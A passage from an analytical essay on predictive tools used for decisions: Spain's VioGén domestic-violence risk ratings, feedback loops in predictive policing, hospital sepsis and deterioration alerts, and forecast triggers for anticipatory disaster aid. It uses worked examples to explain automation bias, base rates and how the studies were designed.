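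VioGén also directs attention to particular cases. Since 2019, a separate scale has marked those that could turn lethal. For these cases, the system adds a notice to the police report, warning the judge and recommending a fuller assessment.

### Where the 95% figure comes from

Officers keep the automatic rating in 95% of cases, according to Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, which summarises an outside audit and concludes that the decision "is being left to an algorithm". Eticas' *Auditoría Externa de VioGén* (2022) takes the figure from a 2014 study by Jorge Zurita, as do González Álvarez and colleagues in a book the ministry published. The auditors did not count overrides themselves, and could hardly have done so, because the ministry had not approved their offer of a free internal audit. They worked from public information and interviews with survivors,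 according to BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*.

The figure is genuine, but it predates the questionnaires police have used since 2016. Officials gave journalists about the same number in 2024, though they may have been repeating the old one.

A 95% acceptance rate would not prove automation bias even if it were current. Agreement is weak evidence with any tool, and two features of VioGén make it weaker still. One is that officers can only raise ratings. Suppose an officer forms her own view of 1,000 cases. She agrees with 850 ratings, thinks 100 are too high and thinks 50 are too low. She raises the 50 and has to leave the 100 alone, so her acceptance rate is 95% although she disagreed with 150 ratings. A colleague who raises 50 ratings on a whim and never thinks about the others has the same rate. (González Álvarez and colleagues describe officers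 as free to choose whichever level they think right, so this restriction may be newer than Zurita's figure.)

The other feature is that the officer supplies the answers and has to decide whether a man's jealousy is "exaggerated" or his behaviour "controlling", so the rating already contains some of the officer's judgement. An officer who is worried about a woman may also answer the doubtful questions in a way that raises the rating. The records would then show that the officer accepted the computer's rating.

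As with the bail judges, the ministry could learn more by asking a random sample of officers for their own view before showing them the automatic rating. Researchers would also need the case files to find low-rated cases in which the officer had noted a danger the questionnaire leaves out, such as the man having just discovered the woman's new address, and count how often the officer raised the rating.

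Second opinions would help find such cases. *Evaluación de Riesgos en Víctimas de Violencia de Género* compared police and forensic assessments in 95 urgent reports and found that they differed in 11 (11.6%). If the forensic team does not know the police rating, a disagreement shows that someone else read the same situation differently, but not who was right.

### Women killed after low ratings

Since 2007, current or former partners have killed at least 247 women whom VioGén had assessed, according to The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024). A judicial review covered 98 of these killings. VioGén had rated 55 of those women at negligible or low risk, according to a copy of the investigation in the AI Incident Database, an archive of reported harms.

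These deaths are the most serious charge against the system, but most women in it had low ratings. About 83% of the 92,000 active cases in 2024 had one of the two lowest ratings. If the ratings had no predictive value, about 83% of the women killed should also have had low ratings, but only 56% did. This suggests that a woman with a higher rating was nearly four times as likely to be killed as a woman with a low one, though the estimate is rough because the killings and the active cases come from different periods. Martínez Garay, García Ortiz and colleagues, researchers at two universities in Valencia, found the same tendency for 2013 to 2015, when 0.01% of cases at the lowest level ended in a killing, compared with 0.32% among women with higher ratings.

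The formula therefore separates more dangerous cases from less dangerous ones, but more than half of the reviewed deaths were among women it had placed at the bottom of its scale. The New York Times reports that 8% of women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those at low risk later reported further harm. The labels made the problem worse, because officers and the women themselves may not take "low" to mean a one-in-seven chance.

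The ratings are also hard to check against what happened later. Protection starts as soon as VioGén detects risk, and González Álvarez and colleagues point out that it is more intensive at higher levels. If a guard prevents an attack, the records show a woman with a high rating who came to no harm, and the rating looks like a false alarm. Researchers call it performative prediction when acting on a forecast changes the outcome it was meant to predict. Here it makes the tool look less accurate than it is, and the four-to-one ratio may be too small because women with higher ratings also had more protection.

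The deaths do not show how often officers ignored contrary evidence. In some cases, nothing in the file may have pointed to a killing. In others, an officer may have had good reason to raise the rating but trusted the low one, which would be an omission error. Only the case files could show which happened in each case.

Martínez Garay and colleagues argue that no forecast could prevent every killing without unacceptable consequences. Between 2014 and 2023, partners or former partners killed an average of about 53 women a year, and only about 16 of them had previously reported the man. The scale for lethal violence detects roughly 80% of such cases, or about 13 of the 16. But in 2024 there were about 11,000 cases a month that the scale had marked as potentially lethal. If judges jailed the man in every one, they would detain about 846 men for each killing they prevented.

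That ratio is probably too pessimistic, because it counts the 16 women who died despite whatever protection they had and leaves out any whom the police saved. But Martínez Garay and colleagues are right to conclude from it that the same forecast can justify more police visits without justifying detention, since a mistaken visit wastes an officer's time, while a mistaken detention puts a man in jail. The distinction matters because judges also see the ratings and can use them when deciding on protective measures.

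### The ministry's reply and the 2025 version

The ministry's main defence is that the rating never depends on the formula alone, because an officer who knows the case can correct it. The rules do allow this, but it answers the criticism only if officers raise low ratings when they should, and the published figures cannot show whether they do. González Álvarez and colleagues also report that the questionnaire still predicted repeat violence in a test on 7,147 new complaints from late 2016. Martínez Garay and colleagues say the little evidence available suggests that using VioGén reduces further violence, but they complain that researchers outside the ministry cannot get the data to check how it performs.

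In January 2025, Spain's government announced an overhaul of its domestic-violence system after questions about whether the system worked, The New York Times reported in *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). The new software, VioGén-2, had been running since October 2024, and the new rules took effect in mid-2025, according to the Ministerio de Política Territorial y Memoria Democrática's *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure* (2025).

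The clearest change is that the lowest level, "no risk detected", has been replaced by "low", which includes a 24-hour police contact. The Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad admits in its rules that the old label clashed with later events, since some women with that rating later suffered serious attacks. Officers must also tell each woman her level, the main reasons for it and the specific dangers she faces, and record that they have done so. In the outside audit, only 35% of women knew their rating. A woman who knows she is at "low" risk, and why, can object that the officer left something out.

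If VioGén once marked a case as potentially lethal, officers now see this on screen during later assessments, even if the latest answers no longer trigger the warning. This gives an officer who sees a "low" rating a reason to look at the history again. But the formula is still fixed, officers can only raise its result, and someone still has to notice when a dangerous case gets a low rating.

Women born abroad are overrepresented at the lowest risk levels, although surveys suggest that they suffer more frequent and more serious violence than women born in Spain. The ministry says this is because they report fewer new attacks after the first complaint. Martínez Garay and colleagues suggest that these women may suffer just as many new attacks but go back to the police less often. If so, the formula counts a lack of new reports as a lack of new attacks.

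As evidence, the researchers counted women killed between 2015 and 2021 after an earlier complaint. Of these women, 43 were born in Spain and 41 abroad, and the rate per head of population was about five times as high for women born abroad. This is weaker evidence than it seems because women born abroad also make more complaints per head, so more of them would appear in this count even if VioGén rated everyone equally well. A fair test would compare killings per case at the same risk level, but the ministry has not published the numbers needed.

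### How a patrol map confirms itself

Patrol maps have the same problem with records and can make it worse over time. The software uses recorded crimes to forecast where crime will happen, and police record more crime where they spend more time.

Suppose two areas, A and B, each have 100 crimes a month. Nobody calls the police, so the only recorded crimes are those that patrols see, and each patrol sees three a month. The force has ten patrols and happens to start with six in A and four in B. Each month, the map marks the area with more recorded crime, and the commander moves one more patrol there.

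| Month | Patrols in A | Patrols in B | Recorded in A | Recorded in B | A's share of records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 18 | 12 | 60% |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 21 | 9 | 70% |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 24 | 6 | 80% |

By the third month, A seems to have four times as much crime as B, although nothing has changed in either area. The forecast also seems accurate, since the map predicted more crime in A and the police found more there. Patrolling an area can therefore make a wrong forecast look right. This feedback loop is another case of performative prediction, but its effect is the opposite of VioGén's, where protecting a woman can make a correct warning look wrong.

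A more cautious commander might divide the patrols in proportion to recorded crime. In this example, the split would stay at 60 to 40, so the force would never find out that the areas are equal. The result is worse if the areas really do differ. If A had 120 crimes and B had 80, and each patrol saw 3% of the crimes in its area, A's share of the patrols would rise from an even split to 60% after one month, 69% after two and 77% after three. Eventually nearly every patrol would be in A, although A has only 60% of the crime.

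Ensign, Friedler and Neville (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, prove that this happens in a mathematical model of patrol forecasting, and link its severity to the difference in crime between areas. Their remedy adjusts the data before it reaches the forecasting software, so police can keep the software and still learn the true crime rates. The first month of the table illustrates the idea. Dividing recorded crimes by patrols gives three per patrol in both areas, so the apparent difference disappears. Some patrols must still visit B, because no adjustment can recover crimes from an area that no one patrols.

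Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran a simulation that applied the algorithm behind PredPol, a commercial patrol-forecasting program, to drug-crime records from Oakland, California. According to the *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019), they showed that the program would mark predominantly Black neighbourhoods as hot spots, and new arrests there would then become training data. Drug offences are close to the worst case for this feedback loop, because buyers and sellers seldom call the police and most of the records come from officers' own activity.

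Directing attention can therefore do harm even if officers judge everything they see correctly. An officer in A may have good grounds for every arrest and never treat the map as evidence against anyone. Checking the map's advice more carefully would not help her, because she would go to the marked streets and find crime. The evidence that the map is wrong is in B, where she isn't patrolling. This is an omission error built into the patrol schedule, and it leads to more stops and arrests for people in A and less help for victims in B.

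The Colorado child-welfare teams had some protection from this problem because teachers, neighbours and relatives decided which children came to the teams' attention, regardless of the scores.

### Victim reports and field trials

PredPol's developers replied that their program did not use arrests or drug offences. It used the type, place and time of reported crimes, mostly burglaries and car thefts, which victims report whether or not an officer is nearby. This is a good reply to the Oakland simulation, but it only partly addresses the general problem, because Ensign and colleagues found that reports from the public weaken the feedback loop without removing it.

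The areas with 120 and 80 crimes show why. Suppose residents now report 30% of crimes, and patrols find others as before. If the commander divides the patrols in proportion to all recorded crime, A's share settles at about 65%. That is much better than nearly 100%, but still above A's 60% share of the crime. The remaining error comes from crimes the patrols discovered themselves, so a program that used only victims' reports would avoid it.

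The map would still depend on who calls the police. If the two areas have 100 crimes each, but people in A report 40 and people in B, who trust the police less, report 20, the map will show twice as much crime in A. As with women born abroad in VioGén, people who report less appear safer. In this case people in B lose out, because more of their burglaries are missing from the map.

The simulations also leave out deterrence. If officers in A deter burglars, victims there will report fewer burglaries, A's forecast will fall, and the patrols will move elsewhere. The loop may therefore correct itself for crimes that victims report. That depends on how much crime the patrols prevent, which only field trials can measure.

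George Mohler and colleagues, some of whom had helped to found PredPol, reported trials in Los Angeles and in Kent, England, in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (2015). The algorithm's maps predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as those of the forces' own analysts. In Los Angeles, where officers were randomly assigned the algorithm's map or an analyst's each day, patrols that followed the algorithm reduced crime by an average of 7.4%, while those that followed the analysts had no significant effect. The 7.4% is less certain than the comparison of maps because it depends on how crime varied with the time officers spent in the marked places, which was not randomized. A RAND Corporation trial of a different forecasting program in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no statistically significant reduction in property crime.

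Some of the same researchers later used the Los Angeles trial to look for biased arrests. The ethnic mix of people arrested did not differ significantly between days when police used the algorithm's map and days when they used the analyst's. This is the best evidence against the claim that the software made policing more discriminatory, but it only compares the algorithm with the analysts. If the analysts were already sending patrols to the same neighbourhoods too often and the algorithm did likewise, the comparison would not reveal the problem. More arrests took place where the algorithm predicted crime, but no more than the higher crime there would explain. The trial was too short to show whether the records drifted over several years, which is the main worry about feedback.

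Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020, and the company, by then called Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023. Police forecasts of where crime will happen have continued, partly because legal limits on crime prediction mostly concern forecasts about individuals. In August 2025, the British government announced plans for an AI map to predict where crime is likely in England and Wales, with a target date of 2030. Its planners will have to decide whether crimes that officers find on patrol count towards the next forecast, and whether some patrols should still go to places the map doesn't flag.

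## Hospital alerts that predict deterioration

A hospital ward has more patients than its nurses can watch at once. A patient's pulse, breathing or alertness can change for hours before a cardiac arrest or an emergency move to intensive care, and on a busy night nobody may notice. Hospitals use early-warning models to send staff to such patients in time. A nurse can check a warning at the bedside within minutes, which a bail judge or a hotline worker cannot do, so these alerts are well suited to directing staff's attention.

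### From a patient's record to an alert

Kaiser Permanente Northern California, a health system with 21 hospitals, uses a model that Escobar and colleagues (2020) describe in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration*. Its developers fitted it to the records of 649,418 hospital stays, including 19,153 in which the patient deteriorated. Every hour, the model uses a patient's vital signs, laboratory results, mental state, other illnesses and time in hospital to estimate the chance that within 12 hours the patient will die on the ward or need an unplanned transfer to intensive care. If the estimate reaches 8%, the software sends an alert.

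At that threshold, 92 out of 100 such patients will not deteriorate in the next 12 hours. The low threshold makes sense because the first response is only a nurse reading the chart.

Other models forecast sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Treating it early can save lives. Some models also use nurses' notes or track how often nurses check on a patient.

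### What an alert means, and what silence means

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patients, of whom 200 will deteriorate. The model flags 120 of those 200, so its sensitivity, the share of real cases it catches, is 60%. It also flags 490 of the 9,800 patients who will not deteriorate.

| | Will deteriorate | Will not | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 120 | 490 | 610 |
| No alert | 80 | 9,310 | 9,390 |
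| All patients | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Of the model's 610 alerts, 120 are right, or about 20%. This share is the model's positive predictive value. It is low, even though the model flags only 5% of stable patients, because stable patients outnumber those who will deteriorate by 49 to 1. If 1,000 of the 10,000 patients were going to deteriorate, the same model would flag 600 of them and 450 stable patients, and 57% of its alerts would be right.

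A patient with an alert is ten times as likely to deteriorate as the average patient, which is a good reason to check on the patient but is not a diagnosis. If these were sepsis alerts and the hospital gave antibiotics to everyone flagged, it would treat 490 people who did not need them along with the 120 who did.

The 80 patients in the second row are the harder problem. A nurse who assumes that a patient is fine whenever there is no alert will be right 99.1% of the time, but she would be right 98% of the time if she had no model and assumed that every patient was fine. She could work for months before the habit hurt anyone. When it does, she will have made an omission error, because she could have seen the patient's rising pulse or new confusion but did not look because there was no alert.

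### Epic's sepsis model, then and now

Epic Systems, which sells electronic record software to hospitals, released a sepsis model in 2018 that hundreds of American hospitals adopted. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites earlier research on admitted patients that found a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%. So for every 100 patients with sepsis, staff received alerts for 33 of them and for roughly 240 patients who did not have it.

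Many of the correct alerts also came late. The model's first version used antibiotic orders as a predictor, so a score could rise because a doctor had already started treatment. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, the model's accuracy was 87% overall, 63% before clinicians suspected sepsis and 53% before they ordered a blood culture. These figures probably measure how often the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it, so 53% would be close to chance. The commentary adds that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023.

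Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different kind of model, and each hospital can adjust it to its own past patients' records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 organisations still had the original.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 patient encounters in four American health systems. The researchers set each system's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. Between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old version. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, the results were close to the worked example, with sepsis in 1.8% of encounters and 20% of alerts correct. The new version did nearly as well when the researchers counted only scores from before a doctor had ordered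 antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, so it has largely fixed the old version's worst weakness.

Its alerts still burden staff. The software recalculates each score every 15 minutes, and a patient can stay above the threshold for hours. If every high score counted as a separate alert, staff would have to respond to 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis within 12 hours. Another 2026 validation, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found that 14.5% of flagged patients developed sepsis, but only about 4% of the individual high scores were right. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for eight hours, which reduces the number of alerts but doesn't make the remaining ones more accurate.

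Wong and colleagues also calculated the 60% sensitivity without patients who met the sepsis criteria before the model could score them reliably. In the first hour of care, the model gives no reliable score until the laboratory returns a blood count. At the University of Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis already met the criteria by then, and the lack of an alert for them meant only that no blood count had come back. Alerts at the chosen threshold would therefore have reached only about 42% of all sepsis patients there.

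The alerts may also make the model look more accurate than it is. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered a culture and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt a doctor to order both. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this, but the distortion is probably small because the recorded rate of sepsis did not change after hospitals adopted the new version.

### Kaiser's remote nurses

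These accuracy figures don't measure whether alerts save lives. Kaiser's programme provides some of the best evidence on that, and its designers were unusually careful about who received the alerts.

Ward staff did not see the scores. Specially trained nurses working elsewhere received each alert, read the patient's chart and contacted a rapid-response nurse at the hospital. That nurse, who had no regular patients, assessed the patient and called the physician. The physician could start emergency treatment, arrange a move to intensive care or ask for a palliative-care consultation. The remote nurses then followed the case to make sure staff completed these steps. The model produced about one new alert a day for every 35 patients.

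Nineteen hospitals adopted the alert programme one after another between August 2016 and early 2019. Escobar and colleagues used the same model to identify patients who would have set off an alert in hospitals that did not have the programme yet. They compared 15,487 stays in which staff responded to alerts with 28,462 in which no alert was sent but one would have been under the programme. Within 30 days of the real or hypothetical alert, 15.8% of the first group and 20.4% of the second had died. After adjustment for illness, trends over time and other differences, the risk of death was 16% lower with the programme (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%). The researchers estimate that it prevented about 520 deaths a year.

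However, the researchers did not randomise patients, and they chose the order in which hospitals adopted the system mostly for practical reasons. They found no clear change in treatment or monitoring that would explain the fall in deaths, and they accept that a broader change in hospital culture could have caused it. They also could not separate the model's effect from that of the nurses and the response rules, so a hospital that buys only the software has little reason to expect the same result.

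### Why answered alerts look better than unanswered ones

Clinicians using the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a sepsis model from Johns Hopkins University, are prompted to record an evaluation of each alert. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that the system sent 31,591 alerts in 469,419 patient encounters at five hospitals. Clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated. The model identified 82% of sepsis cases. On clinicians' advice, its developers had set it to send an alert only after a sign of organ trouble, which delays alerts somewhat but avoids false alarms. If the clinicians who confirmed the cases had just read an alert suggesting sepsis, the 38% is not fully independent evidence of accuracy.

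A larger study of TREWS compared patients by how quickly staff responded. According to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on the alert within three hours than when they left it unaddressed. The 2026 commentary on Epic calls this a trial, but the review *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* classes it as a cohort study. The review is right, because the study didn't randomize which alerts staff answered.

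Alerts may go unanswered on understaffed wards, where patients get worse care in other ways too. Clinicians may also put off alerts about patients with confusing symptoms, who are harder to treat. Both would make answering alerts look more useful than it is. But if staff rush to the sickest patients, more of the patients they reach will die, which would make answering look less useful.

Timing creates a further error, which can appear even if staff choose patients at random. Suppose 1,000 patients set off alerts and 20 of them will have a cardiac arrest whatever anyone does. Staff plan to visit a random 500 within the next 24 hours, and ten of the 20 arrests are in this group. Four of those ten patients have their arrest before the visit, so the researchers count them as unanswered. The answered group now has six arrests among 496 patients (1.2%), and the unanswered group has 14 among 504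 (2.8%). Although the visits had no effect, they seem to have prevented more than half of the arrests.

*Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, a non-randomised trial from 2026, grouped 2,906 patients with alerts by how staff responded. The 1,409 patients whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours counted as "guided" by the model, and the rest counted as usual care. Cardiac arrests occurred in 1.06% of the guided group and 2.07% of the usual care group. However, a patient who had an arrest before staff could respond could be counted as usual care. Adjusting for how ill the patients were does not remove this timing error, so the difference is poor evidence that the alerts worked. The TREWS study's three-hour window leaves less room for the error but does not correct for understaffing on wards. Kaiser's researchers avoided the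 problem by comparing everyone who crossed the alert threshold, whether or not staff responded well.

### CONCERN and the trials of 2026

The CONCERN trial, published in April 2025, used random assignment. Its model detects signs that a nurse is worried, such as checking a patient more often or at unusual times. Nurses often sense trouble before the vital signs change, but other staff rarely read what they write in the record, according to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors*. CONCERN turns these signs into an hourly score that the whole team can see. The score therefore directs doctors' attention to a judgement that a nurse has already made.

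The researchers randomised 74 hospital units with about 60,000 admissions. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 0.55% of patients died in hospital in units with the score, compared with 0.95% in units without it, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* reports that patients in units with the score were about 25% more likely to move to intensive care. One would expect more of these transfers if doctors acted sooner, so a hospital should not treat every one as a failure.

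According to the same announcement, stays were more than half a day shorter. The researchers have since corrected the estimate to a stay 4% shorter, according to Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*. Half a day would be 4% only if the average stay were about 12 days, so the original claim was probably too large.

CONCERN also depends on nurses continuing to check patients for reasons other than its score. If a low score reassured them and they checked less often, the score would fall further.

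Yin and colleagues reviewed 28 randomised trials of ward surveillance and found no clear effect of predictive models on deaths. Their pooled estimate is compatible with effects from 39% lower odds of death to more than double the odds. It combines only two trials and leaves out CONCERN, which included intensive-care units. One of the two, the CoMET trial, published in 2026, compared beds with and without a display of predicted risk. Clinicians moved patients who seemed sicker into the beds with the display, which undid much of the randomisation and could make the display look harmful.

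The more favourable results of 2026 come from weaker designs. At 11 New Jersey hospitals, mortality among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after Epic's general deterioration score began to alert rapid-response teams, as NJBIZ reported in *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality*. This before-and-after comparison cannot rule out the effect of other improvements in care. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* covers 164,761 admissions to three South Korean hospitals that introduced a model at different times. Cardiac arrests on the wards fell by 21% and deaths in hospital by 15%. In *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe a stronger test that randomises when alerts begin for each group of patients, but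 they have no results yet.

### Neglect, deference and the quiet patient

When most alerts turn out to be false, staff develop a habit of dismissing them unread, which is called alert fatigue. Automation bias is the tendency to defer to the system, as physicians in the Pakistan trial did when they accepted wrong diagnoses. A nurse can show both in one shift if she closes an alert about one patient without looking at him, because the last ten were false, and skips her usual check on another because no alert has appeared.

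Ignoring some alerts is a reasonable use of time. If 4% of alerts are right and each takes five minutes to check, a nurse spends about two hours to find one sick patient, while her other patients wait. At 20%, the same search takes 25 minutes. Raising the alert threshold can make a larger share of alerts correct, but the hospital then misses more patients. Suppose a higher threshold in the worked example flags 80 of the patients who will deteriorate and 160 others. Staff now get 240 alerts instead of 610, and one in three is right. But the number of patients who deteriorate without an alert rises from 80 to 120, and staff who have learned to trust the alerts may be less likely to check on these patients.

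The other remedy is to give the alert to someone who has time for it and a definite next step. A ward nurse with six patients has to fit the alert in among her other work, and if she cannot order treatment, she must also persuade a doctor. Escobar and colleagues cite a hospital study in which ward nurses largely ignored an automated score and outcomes did not improve. Kaiser's rapid-response nurses had time for the alerts and instructions on whom to call.

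Sending alerts to a suitable recipient is not enough, however. In a 2014 randomised trial that sent alerts to a rapid-response team, patients went home sooner but deaths did not fall. Yin and colleagues point out that an accurate alert changes nothing if clinicians have already recognised the problem, or if nobody is clearly responsible for acting on it. They also found no randomised trial that compared predictive models directly with simpler rule-based alerts, so it is unclear how much prediction adds.

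Kaiser's study also provides a rare field test of whether staff neglect patients who trigger no alert. If they did, deaths among those patients should have risen when the programme started. Across 504,889 such stays, the adjusted risk of death was 3% lower, a difference well within the range of chance, although patients took slightly longer to go home. This is reassuring, since the model misses about half of the patients who deteriorate. But Kaiser's ward staff could not see the scores, so a low score could not have reassured them. A hospital that displays a score for every patient would need to measure deaths among its own patients without alerts.

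## Forecasts for governments and aid agencies: triggers, probabilities and scenarios

A minister can't check a forecast of famine or war the way a nurse can check an early-warning alert by walking to the patient's bed. By the time anyone knows whether the forecast was right, it is usually too late to act on it. Policymakers also have more to decide than a bail judge does, including what to do, how much to spend and often which dangers to look at.

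Aid agencies have gone furthest towards predictive use, in which decisions change when the forecast changes. They agree in advance to release money when a flood or drought forecast passes a threshold. Other officials receive a probability and decide for themselves how to respond, or read scenarios, which are stories about how the future might unfold.

### When to act on a flood forecast

Most disaster aid arrives after the disaster. In anticipatory action, agencies pay for help beforehand, such as cash for families who live beside a rising river. The United Nations' Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF) is one of the main funders. Each of its plans has a trigger, agreed activities, money set aside to pay for them, and a way of learning from the results (CERF, 2025). *Anticipatory action reached 9.6 million people in 2025* (Anticipation Hub, 2026) reports that agencies activated such plans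 146 times in 54 countries that year and released almost $120 million. The 9.6 million figure counts the people who received help and doesn't measure how much harm the help prevented.

To set a trigger, planners need to know how likely a flood must be before acting is worthwhile. Suppose it costs C to protect a village, and an unprotected village would lose L in a flood. Assume for now that the protection works completely, and let p be the forecast chance of a flood. Acting costs C whether or not the flood comes. Doing nothing costs L if it comes and nothing if it doesn't, which is p × L on average. Acting is therefore cheaper when

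C < p × L, or p > C / L

If acting costs 1 (C) and a flood the agency hasn't prepared for costs 5 (L), the agency should act whenever the chance of a flood is above 20%. Over ten forecasts of 30%, acting every time costs 10, while never acting costs about 15, because about three floods occur. Over ten forecasts of 10%, acting every time still costs 10, but never acting costs about 5, because about one flood occurs.

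An agency that follows this rule will often help people who turn out not to need it. It should act when the forecast chance of a flood is 25%, even though three times out of four there will be no flood. Aid workers call this acting in vain, and the Red Cross Red Crescent Climate Centre tells agencies to expect it.

If protection prevents only 3 of the 5 units of loss, the threshold rises to 33%. It also rises if acting in vain does damage of its own, for example because farmers leave their fields for nothing and lose part of a harvest. If this extra cost is V, the rule becomes p > (C + V) / (L + V). With V at 1 and all 5 units of loss preventable, the threshold is again 33%.

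MacLeod, Kniveton and Todd (2021), in *Playing the long game*, point out that agencies often lack good estimates of costs and losses, and may leave out whatever they cannot express in money. An agency that leaves deaths out of L will set its threshold too high and act too rarely. As with Kentucky's bail law, the forecast can't determine which mistakes are worse.

### Niger's river gauge

Niger's government and its aid partners had agreed on flood thresholds before the river rose in late 2025. On 9 December, the water in Niamey, the capital, reached 577 cm. The UN's World Food Programme (WFP) saw that activation was getting close and asked for an advance to prepare. By 26 December, the river had met the first threshold, for readiness. The UN's Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF) released some money, which WFP used to complete orders with the payment company and train survey staff. The river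 met the main threshold on 13 January 2026, and CERF immediately released $5 million (Larsen, 2026, *Niger activates its anticipatory action framework as flood risks rise*).

The cost-loss rule explains why the plan had two stages. Training a few survey staff costs much less than paying thousands of families, so a smaller chance of flooding justifies the training.

Niger's trigger was an observed water level, not a forecast probability, so to apply the rule, planners would have to know how often a river that high had led to a damaging flood. If the $5 million would prevent $25 million of losses, releasing it is worthwhile as long as such floods follow more than one time in five.

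Elsewhere, the trigger is a forecast in the ordinary sense. WFP's *Anticipatory Action Activation Mozambique* describes how Mozambique's government acted ahead of seven predicted floods between December 2025 and March 2026, based on forecasts of heavy rain and upstream surges. In Mauritania, seasonal forecasts from the national weather office exceeded preset drought thresholds, which triggered the release of emergency money, according to Middle East Online's *Mauritania bets on early intervention to shield 120,000 people from drought*.

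### Why agencies choose to defer

Anticipatory aid plans are meant to have people do whatever the forecast implies, though a person who did that in a courtroom or a hospital might be showing automation bias. Donors dislike paying for a disaster that may not happen, and an official who wants to wait for one more river reading can always find a reason. Agreeing on the threshold months earlier settles when to release the money while nobody is under pressure. It also protects an official from blame for releasing $5 million before a flood that never comes, much as the legislature's recommendation protected Kentucky's judges.

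Under this arrangement, people still exercise judgement when they choose the threshold and the activities. Jovchevski and colleagues' definition of automation bias requires contrary evidence to be available, and on an ordinary day there is none.

A trigger can still build automation bias into the rules. Suppose the gauge in Niamey jams at a high reading while anyone on the bank can see that the water is low. If officials release the money anyway because the threshold has been met, they commit a commission error by following the plan. If a tributary with no gauge floods and they don't act, they commit an omission error. A good plan therefore needs someone to check the instrument and a way to release money without it.

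The Red Cross's international federation normally releases money when a national society's own threshold is reached. According to Anticipation Hub's *Partners in Mozambique act in anticipation of floods*, it instead released 178,853 Swiss francs (about $225,000) for a recent flood in Mozambique after the government's disaster agency declared an activation, the first time it had paid on that basis. This can help where the Red Cross's own trigger is too narrow, but it also makes payment depend on how promptly a government is willing to declare an emergency.

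Some practitioners want a person to decide each time. At a conference reported by Harvard Kennedy School (2026), Juliette Kayyem, a former US homeland security official, said that prediction should take her "up to the point of decision" and that a human should then be responsible. She was referring to cases such as autonomous weapons. The harm a mistake can do probably explains most of the difference between her view and the use of automatic triggers for drought aid, because cash given to poor families after a wrong forecast still does them some good.

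### Ten years of bad luck

Officials who defer to a trigger also need patience. If a flood comes in one year out of five, with C at 1 and L at 5 as before, there will be about 20 floods in a century, and never acting and always acting will each cost 100. If a seasonal forecast catches 12 of the 20 floods and gives eight false alarms, the agency acts 20 times, which costs 20, and suffers eight unprotected floods, which cost 40. Its total is 60, a saving of 40%.

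But there is a 40% chance that the forecast misses the first flood. If it does, the agency will have lost as much as a neighbour with no forecast, plus whatever it spent on false alarms. A seasonal forecast is tested only once a year, so it may take a long time for the agency's results to approach the long-run average.

MacLeod and colleagues simulated a million centuries for each level of forecast accuracy to estimate how long an agency would wait before it had much assurance that a seasonal forecast had saved it money. The wait could plausibly exceed a decade. An agency that insisted on near-certainty would need a near-perfect forecast. Agencies can judge short-range weather forecasts sooner, because a single cyclone season provides many tests.

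An official who abandons a good trigger after two false alarms is showing algorithm aversion, but a bad trigger could also produce two false alarms. A few years of results are hardly enough to distinguish a good trigger from a bad one, so most of the evidence for a trigger has to come from testing it against past seasons before anyone adopts it.

### Watch lists for conflict

ViEWS, a system run by researchers at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, forecasts deaths in armed conflict for each month up to three years ahead. A foreign ministry could not easily tie automatic payments to these forecasts. Cash helps a family leave a flood plain regardless of why the river rose, but a ministry that expects fighting might send mediators, evacuate its embassy or suspend aid to the government. Each step has drawbacks, and some could make the fighting more likely.

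Such forecasts are more useful as a watch list. An analyst can use them to direct attention to the places with the highest predicted risk and ask what has changed there.

The cost-loss rule still applies, because looking into a case is also an action, and a very cheap one. If an envoy's visit costs $50,000 and has even a small chance of helping to avert a war that would cost billions, a predicted risk of a few per cent is enough to justify the visit. Kaiser's hospitals could set their alert threshold at 8% for the same reason.

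The order of the list also affects which countries get attention. Suppose country A has been at war for years and its predicted chance of serious violence next month is 95%, the same as last month. Country B's chance has risen from 2% to 8%. A list ranked by risk puts A at the top, although the ministry already knows about the war, and may put B too far down for anyone to notice. Ranking by the change in risk would put B first. Under either ranking, countries near the bottom get less attention, so a ministry needs some analysts whose work doesn't start from the list.

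### Warnings that defeat themselves

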